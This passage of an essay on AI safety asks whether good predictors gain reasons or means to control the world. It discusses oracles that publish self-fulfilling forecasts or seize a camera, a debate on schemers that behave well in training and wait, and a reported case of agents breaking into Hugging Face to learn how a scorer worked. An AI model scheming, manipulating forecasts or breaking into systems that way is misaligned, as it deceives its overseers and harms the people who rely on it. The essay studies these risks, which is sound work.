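The distinction gets weaker as the range of experiments grows, because the outcome in one experiment can be the apparatus in another. In Eberhardt and colleagues' scheme for eight variables, for example, the experimenter sets seven of them at some point over three experiments. Somebody who can do that already has considerable control over the system before learning anything about it. By the same reasoning, an AI able to run any experiment on anything would be able to manipulate a great many things. But that control would come from the equipment rather than from predicting well. When a model only supplies probabilities, whoever runs the laboratory keeps that control.

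### Turning a predictor into a policy

A causal model also makes it easy to look for actions that reach a goal. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio describes using an honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. These estimates can then determine what to do, making the predictor the core of a policy, a rule for choosing actions. LawZero plans to build an agent of this kind after its guardrail, with a modified form of training.

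For the greenhouse, the program would be a few lines long. The predictor gives a probability of 0.675 that the bench will stay below 30 °C if someone holds the vent open, and 0.475 if someone holds it shut. The program selects the action with the higher probability, so it opens the vent.

This is steering, and it took almost no work beyond the prediction. It falls well short of control, since the bench still passes 30 °C on about one day in three. Doing better would take a stronger actuator, such as a cooling unit, which the predictor can't supply. But an AI with money, internet access and willing helpers would have far more options than a vent, and it could use good predictions to choose among them. Those predictions may be most of what it had lacked for control.

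Two difficulties remain. First, ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ plans, far too many to ask about individually, so something has to propose promising ones. Second, a search tends to find the predictor's mistakes, so a predictor can be excellent on average and still be a poor guide for a planner. Suppose each of 1,000 possible actions has a true chance of success of 10 per cent, and the predictor is right about all of them except one, to which it gives 90 per cent. A program that picks the action with the highest predicted chance will choose that one every time, although someone who asks about actions at random will seldom come across the error.

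*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related hazard in which a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks the action that leads to the most happy people on camera. Even if every prediction is correct, the planner may end up controlling only what the cameras show, by choosing an action after which people look happy but are not.

### Theorems that run from steering to prediction

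Several recent theorems about world models and capable agents prove that steering well enough requires a predictive model. This is a narrower result than proving that prediction and control always go together.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to work out the probabilities that govern an agent's environment just by watching which goals it chooses. Their result applies to an agent that can pursue many goals, each with up to n stages, and whose success rate on every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

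Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a machine releases a ticket on 70 per cent of pulls of a lever. The agent may commit either to pulling it 100 times and getting at most k tickets, or to pulling it 100 times and getting more than k. A capable agent will take the second option when k is 50 and the first when k is 90. It switches at around 70, and an observer can read the machine's probability from the switch. For a true probability P, the error in such an estimate is at most

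√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error rises to 0.092. An agent that can achieve very long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The researchers had trained the agents on records of random behaviour, so the agents learned to pursue goals from data they didn't choose.

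The proof derives a model from an agent that is good at reaching goals. Deriving an agent from a model would also require a goal. Richens and colleagues note that planning takes a model and a goal and yields a policy, so a model alone doesn't determine a policy. Similarly, someone translating from Japanese into Finnish must understand Japanese but also needs to know Finnish.

The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the agent can get from every state to every other, which is the closest it comes to controllability. The two-quantity system doesn't satisfy this assumption because x₂ can never rise back to 10. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and need only do well on average. It also proves that agents with an incomplete view of their surroundings need a predictive memory. Its central result likewise assumes that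 actions affect what happens next and that every state is reachable.

Simple steering doesn't require a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The greenhouse thermostat is a similar case. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem establishes only that some best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. The theorem does not show that anything that controls a system must model it, though it is often read that way.

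Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions after any of a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

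However, Richens and Everitt's "agents" include systems that control nothing. For simplicity, their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, and their examples include classification and other prediction tasks. A forecaster of the two lamps would therefore count as an agent. To give correct probabilities both after someone forces X on and after someone forces Y on, it must encode which way the wiring runs. Richens and Everitt note that learning this direction generally requires interventional data or extra assumptions. Their result therefore supports claim (a) but does not address claim (c).

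They also prove a converse result that anyone with an accurate causal model can find the best decisions for any utility function over the variables it covers. This formalizes Bengio's remark about policies, and the utility function again has to be supplied separately. It is reassuring for safety that a good model has no goal of its own, but the risk is that people can use it to pursue whatever goal they choose.

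### Whether accuracy rewards control

Whether or not a good predictor could control the world, it might acquire a reason to try, because a controlled world is easier to predict. Bostrom raised this worry about oracles. According to Gwern's summary, he also worried that they might manipulate their users into asking easy questions.

Control could greatly reduce a forecaster's loss. A forecaster who honestly gives a hot afternoon a probability of 0.8 loses 0.72 bits on average, while one who keeps the bench at 22 °C and gives a cool afternoon 0.99 loses about 0.01 bits. If the day's heat is truly uncertain, learning more would not close that gap. Gwern also quotes an old hope, usually credited to von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Control would help most where small disturbances grow quickly, as they do in the atmosphere, because forecasts there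 soon become unreliable.

A system that optimises only its score needn't control the thing people want to know about. In the two-quantity system, an operator with a strong enough input could hold the displayed sum constant by raising x₁ as x₂ shrinks. The reading would then be perfectly predictable, while x₂ would keep shrinking. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, describes the extreme case, in which the most accurate possible predictor of a camera's pictures seizes the camera and feeds it a blank image for ever.

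### Forecasts that make themselves true

Sometimes publishing a forecast is enough to influence what happens. Suppose depositors at a bank stay calm if the published probability of a run is 50 per cent or less, and a run then happens 5 per cent of the time. If the published figure is higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and a run is 99 per cent likely. A forecast of either 5 per cent or 99 per cent would therefore be accurate once published. The expected log loss is 0.29 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, so a system that picks whichever forecast will score best publishes 99 per cent and makes a run almost certain.

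One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its forecast for the bank would be 5 per cent. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that an ordinary sequence predictor can make such predictions without a reward function. One objection in the comments on the LessWrong post is that a missing forecast also gives people information. People who expected an answer and got none might behave unusually, and the oracle would then be predicting that behaviour.

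Myopia, which means looking only at the current question, isn't enough protection. A myopic oracle has no reason to make next year's questions easier, but it would still announce 99 per cent because the announcement improves today's score. A counterfactual oracle that isn't myopic might use its answers to make later questions easier. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats whether an oracle is myopic and whether it is counterfactual as separate design choices, and the LessWrong post ended up requiring both properties.

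Publishing a forecast may also make it wrong, whatever the forecast is. If drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a jam is above 50 per cent, and crowd onto it otherwise, every published figure could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the figure closest to the chance of a jam that results from publishing it. Their training rule, consequence invariance, aims to keep the Predictor itself from learning to exploit any effect its forecasts have on outcomes.

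### Whether training would produce a predictor that schemes

Developers normally train predictors on fixed records, so seizing a camera would not improve a predictor's training score. The LessWrong post acknowledges this but argues that the danger could still arise. A very general predictor chooses which inputs to attend to and which computations to run, and training shapes all those choices to improve accuracy. When it becomes capable enough to hack the computer it runs on, it might extend the same pattern and use that ability to improve accuracy too. The post calls such a system a consequentialist, meaning that it considers every route to its objective. The post presents this as a default expectation and expresses uncertainty about it.

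A commenter replied with an argument about gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error on the examples at hand. If part of a network starts shading its forecasts to make later questions easier, giving 0.6 where the evidence supports 0.8, this raises the error on the current example by 0.13 bits on average, and gradient descent acts to correct it. Even if the shaded forecast would have reduced error by 50 bits over the following year, that reduction is never part of the error computed from fixed records, so nothing in the training favors shading.

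The author answered that a clever enough schemer would behave perfectly in training and wait, so it would be indistinguishable from an honest predictor during training. The commenter replied that training also can't rule out a network that predicts well until release and then crashes or shows a picture of a paperclip, and nobody treats those as likely. The commenter also argued that an imperfect schemer would have to come before a perfect one. The imperfect schemer would sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training and distort a forecast at the wrong moment. Training would then weaken the part of it that schemes, and learning not to scheme is simpler than learning to scheme undetected.

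The commenter seems to have the stronger argument for a network trained only on fixed records, one question at a time. The analogy with the paperclip picture is less convincing, because planning skills that improve accuracy could lead to scheming but not to showing a paperclip. But the post doesn't explain how the network would come to use those skills to influence the outside world when training never rewards it.

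The reply depends heavily on how developers train the system. If they reward it for the results of a long series of searches, experiments and forecasts, the gradient depends on how early actions affect later scores. Many of today's agents learn in roughly this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes another exception. A predictor that chooses each output only for that output's accuracy may describe how to turn the world into a supercomputer if it is predicting an agent that would do so, even though it won't set out to do this itself.

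### Agents that seek knowledge

Scoring a system on what it learns creates a different incentive from scoring it on accuracy. In 2011, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau formally defined "knowledge-seeking" agents, which choose actions only for the information they expect to gain. The three scoring rules below differ in whether and why they encourage a system to keep the greenhouse at a steady 22 °C.

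| What the system's score measures | Effect of holding the greenhouse at 22 °C |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on fixed past records | None, since the records stay the same |
| Accuracy on all future readings | Better score, since the readings become easy to predict |
| Information gained from future readings | Worse score, since the readings stop teaching anything |

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep the world unchanged, and might well break the heater to see what happens. It also has no reason to seek pure noise, provided its designers define information carefully. Each toss of a coin known to be fair carries 1 bit of surprise but reveals nothing about how the world works. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter presented a version of the agent for worlds that contain chance. They proved that this agent doesn't count noise as information, and that it learns to predict the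 consequences even of actions it never takes.

Such an agent would still have reason to seek control over instruments, computers and other means of learning, though it would have no preference about the results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed to be mainly seeking information about how an automated scorer worked. However, those agents were trying to pass a test and were not pure predictors.

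Unlimited curiosity also endangers the agent itself. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter studied agents that explore thoroughly enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible in any computable environment. Under an assumption about what the real environment contains, they proved that such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, because an agent that tries everything eventually does something it can't undo. Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, much as Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead designed an agent that lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it explores, and learns from the results. It explores more often when it expects to learn more.
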